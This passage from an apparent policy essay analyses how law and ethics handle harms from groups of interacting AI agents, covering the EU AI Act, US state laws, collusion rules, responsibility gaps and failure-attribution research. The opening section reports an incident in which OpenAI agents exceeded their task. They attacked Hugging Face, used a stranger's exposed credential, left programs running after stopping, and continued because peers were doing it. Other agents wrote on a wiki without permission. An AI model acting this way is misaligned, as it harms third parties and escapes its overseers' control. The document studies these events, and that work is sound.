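The incident is also only partly an emergent failure in the sense used earlier, although interaction clearly mattered. Before finishing, some agents left small programs that would send information about the scorer to the board after the agents had stopped. An agent working alone could never have used this information. Interaction also seems to have weakened agents' restraint. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least once, interaction had the opposite effect. An agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, another objected that this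 would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea.

However, individual agents also did things that would have been wrong for an agent working alone. On 13 May, an agent looking for a missing file had already used someone else's exposed credential to search Hugging Face. A tester could have discovered this tendency by giving a single agent an impossible task and leaving a credential within reach. The result would have given OpenAI a good reason to fix the model before running tens of thousands of copies at once, although it would not have shown that 700 agents would join a coordinated attack.

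### If the agents had belonged to several firms

The investigators could reconstruct so much because one company held nearly all the logs. Suppose instead that four firms had each run a quarter of the agents, and that the agents had met on a public website and replied to one another at random. Only one exchange in four would have been between agents of the same firm. In the others, each of the two firms involved would have the reasoning behind only its own agent's side of the exchange.

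The public messages alone would not reliably show who wrote them, because anyone could post under any name on the agents' board. On 13 July, one agent accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, but these signatures show only that two messages came from the same source, not which firm ran it. Wijk and colleagues could usually trace a message to its author because they could search all the transcripts together.

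Establishing the order of events would also be harder. OpenAI's transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. They checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. With four firms, an error of an hour in one firm's records could make its agent appear to have copied a technique it had invented. Each firm would have commercial and legal reasons to withhold information. A firm that shut down its own agents would also leave the other firms' agents running.

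If the agents had belonged to several firms, Hugging Face could still have reconstructed the damage to its systems. Stolen credentials might have linked some of the agents to their owners if every firm had searched its records as OpenAI did. An investigation could then have identified the firms involved without reliably establishing what each firm's agents had contributed.

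## What existing rules apply to, and what they miss

When investigators cannot separate several firms' contributions, this matters for some rules but not others. A duty to report accidents can apply to any firm whose agents were involved, while a ban on price-fixing applies only to firms that had some kind of agreement.

The regulated unit is the thing that a rule tests, licenses or holds to a duty. For a vehicle inspection the unit is the car, and for a driving licence it is the driver. Every car and driver on a road can pass and still be stuck in a traffic jam, and neither rule gives anyone a reason to fix it. In AI law the unit is usually a model, a complete system or a firm. Each rule also has a trigger, the fact that makes the duty apply, and someone needs evidence that the trigger has occurred.

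| Rule | Regulated unit | Trigger | Evidence needed | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | AI system | A listed use, or a safety role in certain products | Instructions, contracts and terms that show the intended use | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | General-purpose model | Capabilities that match the most advanced models | Computing power used in training, test results | In force |
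| California's frontier AI act | Developer | Computing power used in training and, for the heaviest duties, revenue | Training records and accounts | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer | Much the same as in California | Training records and accounts | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Organisation that deploys agents | None, because it is voluntary | The organisation's own risk assessment | Published in January 2026 |
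| EU and US bans on collusion | Firms acting together | An agreement or similar coordination | Signs of contact or a shared plan | In force |

Competition law comes closest to having a group as its unit, but the bans on collusion cover only groups whose members have coordinated.

### Systems, models and firms

Most of the AI Act's requirements for AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. These include AI used as safety components in certain products, as well as systems for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. The provider, who develops the system, must manage its risks, make it suitably accurate and robust, and design it so that people can oversee it. The provider usually checks its own compliance, and no authority approves the system before sale. The deployer, who uses the system, has lighter duties.

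Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Providers of the most advanced ones, which the Act describes as having systemic risk, must evaluate and reduce that risk. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how they can comply.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that both classifications come early in an agent's life. An agent's risks depend on its tools, its permissions and the environment it works in. If a company buys an agent to sort its mail and later lets it make payments, the agent becomes more dangerous even though nobody has retrained the model. Classification is difficult even without such changes. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

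Groups of agents add a further problem, because the Act classifies one system at a time. In the earlier example, the agents running 100,000 home batteries all start charging when electricity is cheap. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, the European Commission's draft of May 2026 leaves out most smart-home appliances whose purpose is comfort or efficiency and whose failure would mean only discomfort or higher bills. By that reasoning, each battery agent, assessed on its own, would probably not be high-risk. A system can also count as a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger people or property, but the batteries could destabilise the grid without any of them malfunctioning.

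An essay in Social Europe compares the AI Act to bank regulation before the financial crisis, when supervisors examined individual banks rather than the financial system. The comparison fairly describes how the Act classifies systems but leaves out part of the Code of Practice. The Code lists coordination failures and collusion with other AI systems among the sources of risk that model providers should consider, and requires them to test models with tools and scaffolding. A developer could therefore test groups of its own agents under the existing rules, but would still have difficulty testing them with a competitor's agents, which may make up most of the group they eventually join.

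In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026), Goemans, Altman and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, propose that governments supplement rules about models with rules about complete systems, firms, delegation to agents and cloud services. One of their reasons is that widespread deployment can produce a collective capability that nobody can predict from the model. This is too strong as a general claim, because researchers have predicted the behaviour of large populations in the naming game from the responses of a single agent. But they needed the agent's full pattern of responses and the rule for who met whom, and no current law requires developers to supply either.

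California and New York apply their rules to developers. Gardhouse and colleagues note that this avoids some of the difficulty of classifying agents but leaves out smaller companies that build or deploy highly capable agents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI.

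California's definition of a catastrophic risk covers the risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer therefore cannot dismiss a risk just because another firm's agents would also have contributed to the harm. But the words "single incident" exclude damage that builds up slowly, as when agents in a benefits system gradually treat some claimants worse than others.

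Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI advises organisations that deploy agents to limit what an agent can do, make particular people accountable for it, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly. It also recommends testing agents together as well as individually, so it addresses collective behaviour more directly than the other texts here. However, the framework is voluntary, and an organisation can only test agents it has access to.

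### Article 73 and serious incidents

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. These are incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The requirement's aims include detecting risks early and ensuring accountability, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

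In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (January 2026), Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz argued that the draft guidance had a serious loophole because its wording suited incidents in which a single system fails once. They wanted the Commission to state that unexpected behaviour can also arise from interaction between systems, and to include harm that accumulates over many occurrences. They also wanted users, researchers and whistleblowers to be able to report incidents, because each provider may see only part of the problem.

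The examples support different parts of this argument. The flash crash of 2010 involved many systems interacting rapidly. In a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, the attackers divided their work into harmless-looking tasks for Claude, but one provider could in principle see all of those tasks. This case supports counting cumulative harm, but it does little to show that responsibility was spread among providers. The third example, pricing algorithms that raised German petrol prices, does involve several independent systems. But petrol pricing is not on the list of high-risk uses, and higher fuel prices are hard to fit within the harms that define a serious incident, so new wording in the guidance would not bring this case under Article 73.

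The Act is also broader than the criticism of the guidance suggests. A serious incident can result from an AI system "directly or indirectly", and a provider must report it once it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, even if nobody has proved that the system was decisive. Suppose the two agents in the substation example, one of which reported that the grid was "stable" while the other told residents to resume normal use, had come from different companies. Each company could see from the logs that its agent had probably contributed to the second power cut, so each would have to report it if its agent counted as high-risk.

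The rule is harder to apply when hundreds of agents each contribute a little, because each provider may honestly conclude that its own agent probably made no difference. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that the link is difficult to establish when a harm results from several components and systems, and when different organisations hold the information needed to analyse it.

The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026, but Gardhouse and colleagues, writing after lawmakers amended the Act in June, still called it a draft. The amendments matter more than the guidance's wording because they postponed the high-risk classification to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for products and their safety components. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will have practically no effect before those dates. Fernández Ashman and colleagues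 treated the deadline as seven months away, but the Commission now has much longer to address their criticism.

### What OpenAI reported in 2026

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which is already in force, requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines for a first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. For a disruption or a death, a reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to require a report. The provider must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

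OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack on Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider that incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be. The duties in Article 55 begin when a company places a model on the market, as The Next Web notes in *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, and this may leave a gap. The attack mainly used an internal model that OpenAI had never released, but a small share of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which may have been enough to bring the incident within the Act. If every agent had run on the internal model, the legal duty would have been less clear, even though the damage to Hugging Face would have been the same.

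The second incident began earlier but became public only in September. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, as a message board. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* reports that they had permission to read the site but not to write on it. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages and attributed them to 3,103 agents. People outside the company could measure some of the agents' collective behaviour because it took place on a public site.

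OpenAI also filed an incident report about the wiki, but the Commission did not say when it received the report or which provision it came under. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the event met the Act's definition, because nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and the damage to a dormant wiki was small. The Code of Practice has no obvious deadline for such a case, as Constantin (2026) also notes in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

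Hennis also points out that the Code requires providers to reassess their safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that risks are no longer acceptable, but requires them to report only serious incidents. This omission is important for groups of agents. The agents on the wiki did little measurable harm, but about two months before the attack on Hugging Face they had shown that they could organise themselves on someone else's site. A prompt near-miss report could have given the AI Office the same warning that OpenAI's staff failed to act on, although the Commission did not gain its enforcement powers until August.

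In a third case, the AI Office knew about an incident connected with RubyGems, which distributes software packages, but OpenAI had not filed a formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* describes this as a failure to follow the EU's rules, but acknowledges that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

These legal doubts concerned the severity of the harm and whether the model was on the market, not the number of agents. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) likewise concludes from the Hugging Face attack that companies need stronger duties to share information. The loophole for interacting systems has not yet had a comparable test, because one company's agents were at the centre of the Hugging Face and wiki incidents.

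### Information that no single firm holds

Risk management under the AI Act depends on firms sharing information with one another. The model's provider knows how it trained and tested the model but cannot foresee every tool that customers will connect to it. The company that builds an agent chooses the tools but may know little about the model's weaknesses. The deployer sees what the agent does in use. Toolmakers often belong to none of these categories, so the Act relies mainly on contracts to get their cooperation.

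Gardhouse and colleagues argue that interacting agents make this worse, because governing them requires "ecosystem-level information that no single actor can obtain on its own". If three separate companies ran the routing agent and the two lenders from the earlier example, each could report honestly to the regulator without any of them discovering the gap in approvals between the two groups of applicants.

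However, regulators can obtain data that the companies cannot. National authorities can demand the documentation and datasets of high-risk systems and, under some conditions, their source code. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. Once the rules apply, an authority could therefore collect approval figures from both lenders, ask the router's operator for its referrals, and quickly calculate the gap. Article 82 also allows an authority to require changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, so showing that every agent passes its own checks is not a complete defence.

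The AI Office has similar powers over general-purpose models and has begun to use them. By 1 September 2026 the Commission had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers, according to ABC Color. The Commission can fine a model provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body should pool the information that authorities already collect under the Act, which would require no new theory of collective behaviour.

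These powers are most useful once somebody suspects a problem. An authority with no reason to connect the router with the lenders will not ask for the three sets of figures, and the companies may fall under authorities in different countries. Much of the information that providers must supply also describes a system before it goes on sale, so it soon goes out of date for agents whose tools and partners change. Staff are also scarce. In late 2025 the AI Office had about 125 employees for all its work, including promoting AI as well as regulating it. METR, which concentrates on the risks of advanced agents, had 30.

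### Petrol prices and the need for an agreement

Pricing algorithms are a useful test of the law because researchers have measured their collective effect in a real market. Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to the federal competition authority almost immediately, mainly so that drivers can compare prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues used these records in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a 2020 working paper later published in the *Journal of Political Economy*.

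The records showed every price but not whether a person or software had set it. Pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017, so the researchers looked for stations whose behaviour changed abruptly around that time. They measured how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. If at least two of these measures shifted at about the same time, they treated the station as having adopted the software.

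The researchers used decisions by each brand's headquarters to help separate the effect of the software from the reasons for buying it. A station might buy the software because its market was already changing, and its margins might have risen anyway, so simply comparing adopters with other stations could have been misleading. If a brand promoted the software across its network, a station's adoption depended less on local conditions.

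In the 2020 version, adoption raised average margins by about 9% at stations with local competitors but had no such effect at stations without any. If the software had only predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have benefited too. In markets with exactly two stations, margins did not rise when only one adopted the software, but rose by about 28% when both did, which is just over 2 cents on a margin of 8 cents a litre.

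The two-station result closely matches the test for an emergent failure. The same kind of software had no measurable effect on margins against one kind of rival and a large effect against another, so nobody could have found the effect by examining one station alone. Margins also took about a year to rise, which is consistent with the programs gradually learning not to undercut one another. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers inferred which stations used the software and never saw the programs. The programs were also specialised pricing tools, not agents built on language models.

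The study shows that a regulator can measure collective behaviour across competing firms when the law makes each of them supply the right data. It could have measured this effect better if stations had also reported when they installed pricing software. But even a perfect measurement would not prove that anyone broke the ban on collusion, which in both the EU and the United States applies to agreements and similar coordination between firms. A firm may generally watch its rivals' prices and adjust its own in response. If two programs learn on their own that undercutting is unprofitable, customers can face cartel prices even though the firms never agreed to anything.

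New American laws and enforcement in 2025 and 2026 mostly targeted pricing tools that competitors share. In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, that would stop it from basing those recommendations on competing landlords' current private data. New York has restricted landlords' use of shared rent-setting software since December 2025. Since January 2026, California has banned the use of a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and has made it easier for plaintiffs to get such a case past its first stage.

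Courts have not treated every use of a shared pricing tool as collusion. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a case against hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had licensed the same pricing software. The customers who sued did not pursue on appeal their claim that the hotels had agreed with one another, and the court found that the licences themselves did not restrain competition. These rules are even less likely to cover two firms whose separately built agents respond only to public prices.

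Germany has a power that fits the petrol study better. Since 2023 its competition authority has been able to impose remedies after an inquiry finds a significant and continuing malfunction of competition, even if no firm has broken the law. In 2025 it opened a case under this power about price quotations in the wholesale fuel trade. Because the power depends on the state of the market, a measurement of the collective outcome can justify action without proof of an agreement. The authority must still predict which remedy would work. Limiting how often stations may raise prices, for example, could make them compete harder or make their prices easier for rivals to follow.

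### Risks that no existing actor can address

Competition authorities at least exist, but for some other collective failures, nobody has both the information and the power to intervene. Reid and colleagues identify who could act on each of the risks they examine, and find gaps that neither individual organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close.

These gaps grow as shared governance weakens. In a marketplace, a retailer can stop only its own agent, but the operator can use its rules to deal with the others. In the open setting, controls depend on public infrastructure and collective action, and failures can involve whole populations of agents. For example, Reid and colleagues mention populations that could copy themselves or gain abilities that no single agent has and nobody approved.

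The agents on DseWiki had an identifiable owner, OpenAI, which could stop them, and the site's operator could defend the site. If the 3,103 agents had belonged to hundreds of unknown owners, the operator could still have blocked them, but they could have moved to another site and nobody could have stopped them all. A model provider could have cut off the agents that used its service, but not those running on models their owners had downloaded. Reid and colleagues do not recommend particular laws for such cases. They also leave out direct dealings between consumers' agents, so there may be further gaps.

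Placing duties on firms may seem simpler than finding the right technical unit to regulate, since most agents have a company behind them. Such duties would have covered much of the attack on Hugging Face. One firm ran all the agents, so a duty to investigate warnings and keep the agents apart would have applied whichever agent made the decisive discovery. The Californian and New York laws are limited in scope, but legislators can lower the thresholds or add firms that deploy agents.

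Such duties are less effective when every firm behaves reasonably. A new duty to prevent unequal outcomes across the whole group would not much help the two lenders and the router's operator, because none of them could tell whether it was complying without the others' figures. Each petrol station, by contrast, only had to report its own prices, which was easy to do and to check, and the combined reports made it possible to study the whole market. The duties can therefore fall on individual firms even when the problem lies in the group, provided that some of those duties supply information about the group to an authority that can act on it. In the open setting, the authority would first have to find out which firm, if any, was behind each agent.

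## Responsibility when no single agent is decisive

Finding the firm behind an agent does not settle whether that firm is responsible for a harm. A person or firm can cause a harm, be to blame for it or have to answer for it, and any of these can be true without the others.

Suppose a bank releases a large payment if at least two of its three checking agents approve it. All three approve a fraudulent payment, and a customer loses her savings. The approvals helped cause the loss. Blame depends on what people knew or should have known, and on whether they could have acted differently. It falls on the fraudster, and perhaps on a manager who ignored a warning that all three agents ran on the same model. Whoever is to blame, the bank has to answer for the loss by explaining it to the customer and putting it right.

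Accountability does not require a traceable cause. The bank can be held accountable for the payment even if it does not know which agent's approval mattered. Blaming a particular person is harder, either because nobody could have foreseen the harm or because too many people contributed to it.

### Responsibility gaps and many hands

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines cause harms for which it would be unjust to hold anybody responsible. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating instructions show who has control. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down the house is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

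A machine that learns while in use does not fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has changed its own settings since it was installed, and that learning by trial and error inevitably produces some errors. If a Mars rover that has learned to judge terrain drives into a hole, the operator did not command it to go there, and the programmer may have written a suitable program. Matthias calls this growing class of cases the responsibility gap.

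The size of the gap depends on how precisely a person must foresee a harm to be responsible for it. The lift's manufacturer could not predict this particular delay but knew that a learning lift would sometimes keep people waiting. Matthias dismisses such statistical knowledge because it is no guarantee against errors. But people are often responsible for risks that they could foresee only in general terms. Nobody would excuse a driver who overtakes on a blind bend because he did not know which car would be coming. Matthias himself allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers. The gap is therefore most convincing where a firm took reasonable care and warned its customers, but an unexpected kind of harm still occurred.

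The many-hands problem can arise without machines. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described it in 1980 among public officials, where so many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result. In the 1990s Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing, where programmers, managers and suppliers all shape a single product. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* adds that people expect an account of what happened when something goes wrong, and that the more complex the system, the harder it is to say who was responsible.

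A responsibility gap can arise with one machine and one owner, because the owner could not foresee the harm. In a many-hands case, everyone may have foreseen it. Ten officials might each sign an order they know is unsafe, reasoning that the other nine signatures would be enough. Better prediction would narrow a responsibility gap, but it would not help with the ten officials, who need a rule that puts one of them in charge.

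Groups of agents can produce both problems at once. The routing agent and the two lenders all contributed to the unequal approvals, and none of them could foresee the result alone. The attack on Hugging Face is a poor example of either problem because one company ran all the agents and its staff had seen warning signs weeks before.

### Two tests for a cause

Under the usual legal test of causation, the "but for" test, a defendant's act caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. If only agents A and B had approved the fraudulent payment, both approvals would count as causes, because the bank would have stopped the payment if either agent had refused. But agent C also approved it, and any two approvals were enough to release the money. The payment would still have gone through if any one of the three had refused, so under this test none of their approvals caused the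 loss.

Legal scholars developed another test for such cases, called NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set). An action is a cause if a set of conditions that actually occurred was enough to produce the harm, but would not have been enough without that action. A's and B's approvals together were enough to release the payment, and B's alone would not have been, so A's approval was a cause. The same reasoning applies to B and C.

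| Agents that approve the payment | Causes under "but for" | Causes under NESS |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A and B | A and B |
| A, B and C | None | A, B and C |

The NESS test gives the sensible answer here, but it can count a great many actions as causes. If 1,000 trading agents each sell the same number of shares, and 600 such sales are enough to cause a crash, all 1,000 sales count as causes. The test cannot identify any one sale as the main cause, and it has no bearing on whether any of the agents' owners did something wrong.

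The table is also based on the assumption that the agents decide independently. Suppose instead that B and C read A's verdict first and usually follow it. If A had refused, they might have refused too, and A's approval would then be a "but for" cause. An investigator could test this by running the same case many times, with A approving in some runs and refusing in others. If the payment went through in 95 of 100 runs when A approved and in 15 of 100 when A refused, A's verdict made a large difference to the risk, although the runs could not prove what would have happened on the day. An investigator who can predict the agents well enough can therefore often answer the causal question, at least in terms of probability.

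### Automated searches for the agent at fault

Researchers have tried to automate such investigations, mainly to help developers repair their systems. A program receives the transcript of a failed run and has to identify the earliest step whose error caused the failure, and the agent that took it. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that identifying the agent is easier, because a program can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent.

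The usual starting point is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, credits it with first defining the task in this form. In its creators' tests, the best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and only 14.2% for identifying the step. *AgenTracer* (2026) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, still generally scored below 10% on attribution. Its developers trained a small model for the task on failures they created by replaying runs with changes or planting faults in them. They say it beat much larger commercial models by up to 18.18% on Who&When. This is a real improvement if others can reproduce it, but the larger models performed poorly to begin with.

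Some of the difficulty lies in the answers that researchers treat as correct. In Who&When, people decided afterwards where each run had gone wrong, and they may have been mistaken. *Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids this by starting with successful runs. The researchers replay the beginning of a run exactly, insert an error and let the agents continue. They keep only the cases where the error turns success into failure, according to *ReCast* (2026), which uses this benchmark to test its own method. The process produced 12,326 failed runs in which the inserted error is known.

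This is essentially a "but for" test, and it fails in the same kind of case. If two agents each make an error that would be enough to ruin the run, correcting only one changes nothing. The benchmark tends to leave out such cases because it counts an inserted error only if the run would otherwise have succeeded. A program could therefore become very good at finding inserted errors and still be useless for the bank, where all three approvals were wrong. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* separates failures with several causes from failures that begin at a single point.

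Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested whether the step that a judge marks as the mistake is the one that made the run fail. They restarted coding agents from successive points in 107 failed runs and measured how often they then succeeded. If an agent succeeds in eight of ten restarts from just before a step but in only one of ten from just after it, that step was probably decisive. The researchers also asked four leading language models to mark the mistakes in these runs.

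Judges from different model families chose the same step in only 21 of 57 cases. At 66% of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success did not fall, and only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step. The newest judges also reported mistakes in eight of ten and ten of ten successful runs. A model can evidently find fault with almost any transcript, which is a good reason not to assign blame on its judgement alone. These runs involved single agents. For a group, an investigator would also have to restore the information every other agent had at each point.

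In other cases there may be no single right answer. *DeFA* (2026), which tests another attribution method, notes that some failures in *Who&When Pro* have several acceptable answers. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) collects experts' judgements on 289 failures and scores programs in a way that allows for more than one reasonable view. A developer deciding what to repair may find several plausible answers more useful than one, but they would be much less helpful to a court that had to choose between two firms.

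### The Accountability Horizon theorem

*The Accountability Horizon*, a preprint by Haileleol Tibebu and Hewan Shemtaga, claims that for some groups the problem goes deeper than poor evidence. Even with complete knowledge of the causes, it argues, there is no way to divide responsibility that satisfies four axioms at once:

1. Attributability: a party bears responsibility only if changing its action would change the probability of the outcome.
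2. Foreseeability bound: a party's share of responsibility cannot exceed the probability of the outcome, given that party's action and what it knew at the time.
3. Non-vacuity: at least one party's share reaches some fixed minimum.
4. Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

Suppose three parties together cause a market crash, and the probabilities they could have assigned to it beforehand were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. The foreseeability bound limits their combined responsibility to 0.7, but completeness requires 1. Attributability rules out assigning the remaining 0.3 to an uninvolved bystander, so it stays unassigned. These three requirements therefore conflict even without non-vacuity.

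The theorem gives conditions under which such a shortfall must occur in groups of people and AI agents. It assumes that each agent sometimes acts as its human supervisor would want and otherwise follows its own policy based on private information. At least one feedback loop must include both a person and a machine, as when a doctor reviews a model's advice and enters new findings that affect its next advice. The effects passing round a loop must die down until the group settles into a single stable state. Finally, a party must be able to foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if its own action affects that outcome.

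Each machine receives two scores between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy is the share of its actions that fall outside what its supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The preprint multiplies the two scores for each machine in such a loop and calls the lowest product Λ. It then argues that nobody in the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. If n is the number of parties in the smallest mixed loop, the most responsibility they can bear together is:

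maximum total = n × (1 − Λ)

This maximum total is less than 1 whenever Λ > 1 − 1/n, a threshold called the "accountability horizon". For three parties, the threshold is about 0.667. If Λ is 0.7, each party can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility, so the total is at most 0.9 and at least 0.1 remains unassigned.

The preprint's main examples fall below the threshold. In a hospital where a doctor works with a diagnostic model and a treatment model, Λ is 0.175. In a group of trading agents it is 0.621, and the shortfall appears only after the researchers raise the agents' autonomy to represent a possible future system. The theorem does not apply where officials review AI-written policy drafts but send nothing back, because there is no loop. It also does not cover two pricing agents that react only to each other, or a market where automated selling triggers more selling without settling down.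 These are among the cases where people most worry about collective failure.

The threshold also rises with the number of parties in the loop, from 0.5 for two to 0.9 for ten, because each extra party adds an allowance of responsibility. So the theorem formalizes the responsibility gap but not the many-hands problem, in which extra contributors make responsibility harder to assign.

The proof also seems to be mistaken in inferring that a party who cannot predict the other parties' actions cannot predict the outcome either. But someone who has no idea which route any particular motorist will take can still be nearly certain of a traffic jam at five o'clock. Suppose that only the parties in the loop affect whether the market crashes, and that Λ is 0.7. By the proof's reasoning, each party must assign a probability of at most 0.3 to a crash and at most 0.3 to no crash. These two probabilities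 must add up to 1, so the limit cannot hold in general.

The preprint reports that 3,000 randomly generated groups all behaved as the theorem predicts. This is weak support, because the researchers calculated each group's shortfall from the theorem's own formula, so the test could not have exposed an error in the proof. They acknowledge that it checks only internal consistency, and they leave measuring autonomy in real deployments to later work.

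This criticism doesn't apply to the example with 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, because the example assumes the limits rather than deriving them from autonomy. The axioms conflict whenever such limits add up to less than 1. Whether that conflict matters depends on how good the axioms are.

### Which axioms law and ethics already reject

The formula for attributability is stricter than it looks. The preprint cites the NESS test in support, but the formula changes one party's action at a time, which makes it a probabilistic "but for" test. Suppose that each of the bank's agents approves the fraudulent payment with probability p, independently of the others. One agent's approval then raises the probability of the loss by 2p(1 − p). This increase is 0.5 when p is 0.5, 0.18 when p is 0.9, and zero when all three agents are certain to approve. In that last case, nobody could bear any responsibility, because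 the safeguard was certain to fail. The theorem's assumption about foresight and causal effect rules out this extreme case, but the NESS test handles it much better.

The proof also applies only if nobody outside the loop can affect the outcome. In practice, a firm decides whether to run the agents, what they may do and when to stop them. OpenAI's decision to resume its tests in July affected what happened even though the company was not one of the agents on the message board. According to the preprint, the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome.

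The foreseeability bound is the easiest axiom to give up. If a driver speeds through a village knowing there is a 1% chance of hitting someone, and he hits someone, the bound would limit his responsibility to 1% and leave 99% unassigned, although he acted alone and no AI was involved. Negligence law usually treats foreseeability as a condition for responsibility rather than a measure of someone's share. If the risk was reasonably foreseeable and the driver carelessly took it, he can be responsible for the whole injury. In the market example, a 20% chance of a crash is easily foreseeable, so all three parties could be responsible if they were careless.

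Non-vacuity is sensible when somebody made a large contribution to the harm, but sometimes nobody did. Half a million cars may make a city's air dangerous even though no driver deserves more than a tiny share of the blame. Insisting on a main culprit would encourage scapegoating. Governments deal with such harms by taxing fuel or setting emission standards, which they can do without identifying the worst driver.

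Shares of responsibility don't always add up to 1, as completeness requires. Sometimes nobody is to blame. Before discussing learning machines, Matthias describes a technician who steers a Mars vehicle by remote control, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a sandstorm. He holds nobody responsible and says that society bears the cost of such accidents, for example through taxes and insurance. In other cases the shares add up to more than 1. If two people plan and commit a murder together, each is fully to blame despite the other's help. The preprint cites joint and several liability as evidence that the law rejects incomplete allocation, but that rule can make each wrongdoer liable for the entire loss, so it doesn't fit shares that add up to exactly 1 either.

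Completeness makes much more sense for compensation than for blame. If a customer loses $100,000 and three firms are to compensate her, their payments should add up to $100,000. Limits based on foresight make more sense for blame, because it is unfair to condemn people for what they could not have known. Most of the conflict disappears without the theorem's requirement that one set of shares determine both compensation and blame. Three parties might then deserve only mild blame for a crash and still have to cover the whole loss between them.

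None of the axioms requires a person or organisation to bear the responsibility. In the hospital example, two of the three parties are AI models, so an equal division that satisfied all four axioms would assign two thirds of the responsibility to software. A patient's family would still need someone who could explain the decision and make amends.

### Are responsibility gaps rare or harmless?

Some philosophers doubt that responsibility gaps are a serious problem. *The Accountability Horizon* describes Peter Königs as a "deflationist" who thinks existing institutions can absorb whatever uncertainty remains. It also mentions Daniel Tigard, who published *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* in 2021 and proposes a forward-looking, corrective form of responsibility.

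Such gaps are probably rare when one firm runs all the agents. Somebody chose to deploy them, gave them permissions and decided how closely to watch them. Even if nobody could have predicted the exact failure, an investigator can ask whether those choices were reasonable given what the firm knew. Once a harm has happened, the firm can also foresee that it might happen again. A firm that finds its pricing agents keeping prices high together may have a good excuse the first time, but a much weaker one if it changes nothing and the same thing happens again. Gaps are probably more common in the federated and open settings, because the people who see the harm may have no connection with those who could have prevented it.

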